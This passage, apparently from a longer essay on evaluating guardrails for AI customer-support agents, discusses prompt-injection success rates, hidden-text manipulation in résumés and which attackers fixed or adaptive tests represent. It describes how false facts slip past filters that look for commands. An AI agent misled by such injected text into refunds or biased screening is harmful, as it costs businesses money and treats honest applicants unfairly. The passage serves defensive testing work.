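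Getting money from an agent is also harder than changing its answer. On Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded in 40.6% of tasks where the goal was to alter the agent's answer and in 7.9% of tasks where the goal was to change something in an application, such as by issuing a refund. On GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.4% and 28.5%.

### Lies without commands

Job applicants are a different group of real attackers, who stand to gain from each attempt. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from a recruitment company's systems. They looked for text that software could read but people could not see, such as white letters on a white background, and had a language model judge whether it was an attempt to manipulate the screening. About 1% of the résumés contained such an attempt.

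More than 90% of these résumés contained extra skills, invented experience or words from the job advertisement, rather than hidden instructions. Applicants were doing this in 2019, before companies commonly used language models to screen résumés, so much of it is an old trick for fooling keyword searches. It still matters for guardrail tests because, like *AutoDojo*'s false invoices, it gets past filters that look for commands. On a sample with 100 confirmed cases, PromptGuard caught five and another detector, PromptArmor, caught seven.

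Applicants cannot see how the screening software works and learn little from a rejection, so the earlier argument for reusable templates applies to them too. A fixed set of doctored documents would represent them well, but only if it included false facts as well as commands.

### What the surveys cannot see

Each survey's findings largely reflect how it searched. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, and 99% of the injections they found tried to override the model's task. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched for hidden text of any kind, and most of what they found contained no command at all. The web could contain many false invoices and invented product details that no phrase search would catch. Chen and colleagues found injections with a classifier, a list of patterns and the votes of language models, so their collection probably leaves out the least obvious ones too.

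A survey based on an archive would miss an injection that a site shows only to AI agents. The archives also leave out most social media and pages behind a login. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's internet traffic data instead. Khodayari and colleagues note that Unit 42 found injections that change dynamically or disguise their text, which is some evidence that tailored attacks are more common than archive-based surveys show.

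None of these surveys covers private messages, which is the largest gap for the shop. An attacker who wants one company's customer records would send an email or file a ticket, and neither would appear on the public web. The surveys also leave out what customers type to support agents, the channel that the false supervisor and the impatient customer use. Few of the companies that hold those conversations publish them.

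### Which attackers a fixed cast represents

How closely a fixed test resembles a real attacker depends largely on what the attacker learns from a failed attempt and what they could gain by trying again.

| Real attacker | What the attacker learns from a failure | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner or mass mailer with one text | Usually nothing | Stored injections collected from real use |
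| Applicant or seller who hides false details in a document | Little more than the decision | Fixed documents with false facts |
| Customer who tries one lie and gives up | One refusal | Fixed persona |
| Customer who keeps changing the story | Every reply | Adaptive attacker in the chat window |
| Skilled attacker with much to gain | Replies, and perhaps how the guardrail works | Adaptive attacker with a large budget, or people |

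Fixed tests suit the first three rows, and most attacks in the surveys belong to the first two, which counts in favour of fixed tests. A team that ran only adaptive attackers could miss a crude template that works on its agent, as *AutoDojo*'s results showed.

The surveys give further reason to test with fixed text in documents, but no further reason to test with the usual personas, who type in the chat window. An angry customer or a fake administrator fairly represents an attacker's first attempt, but a customer who wants $90 and has nothing to lose could easily try again.

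The most common attackers may cause the least damage. Thousands of site owners asking for random numbers would cost the shop almost nothing, while one person who found a lie that worked could use it on hundreds of orders or pass it on to others. The shop should weigh each type of attacker by likely losses as well as by how common it is.

The shop could fill part of the gap from its own chat logs by counting how many customers came back within a week of the agent refusing them a refund, and how many of those changed their story. If almost nobody changed their story, the scripted personas would represent its present attackers fairly well. If many did, the shop could use their second and third messages to choose which tactics its adaptive attacker should try first.
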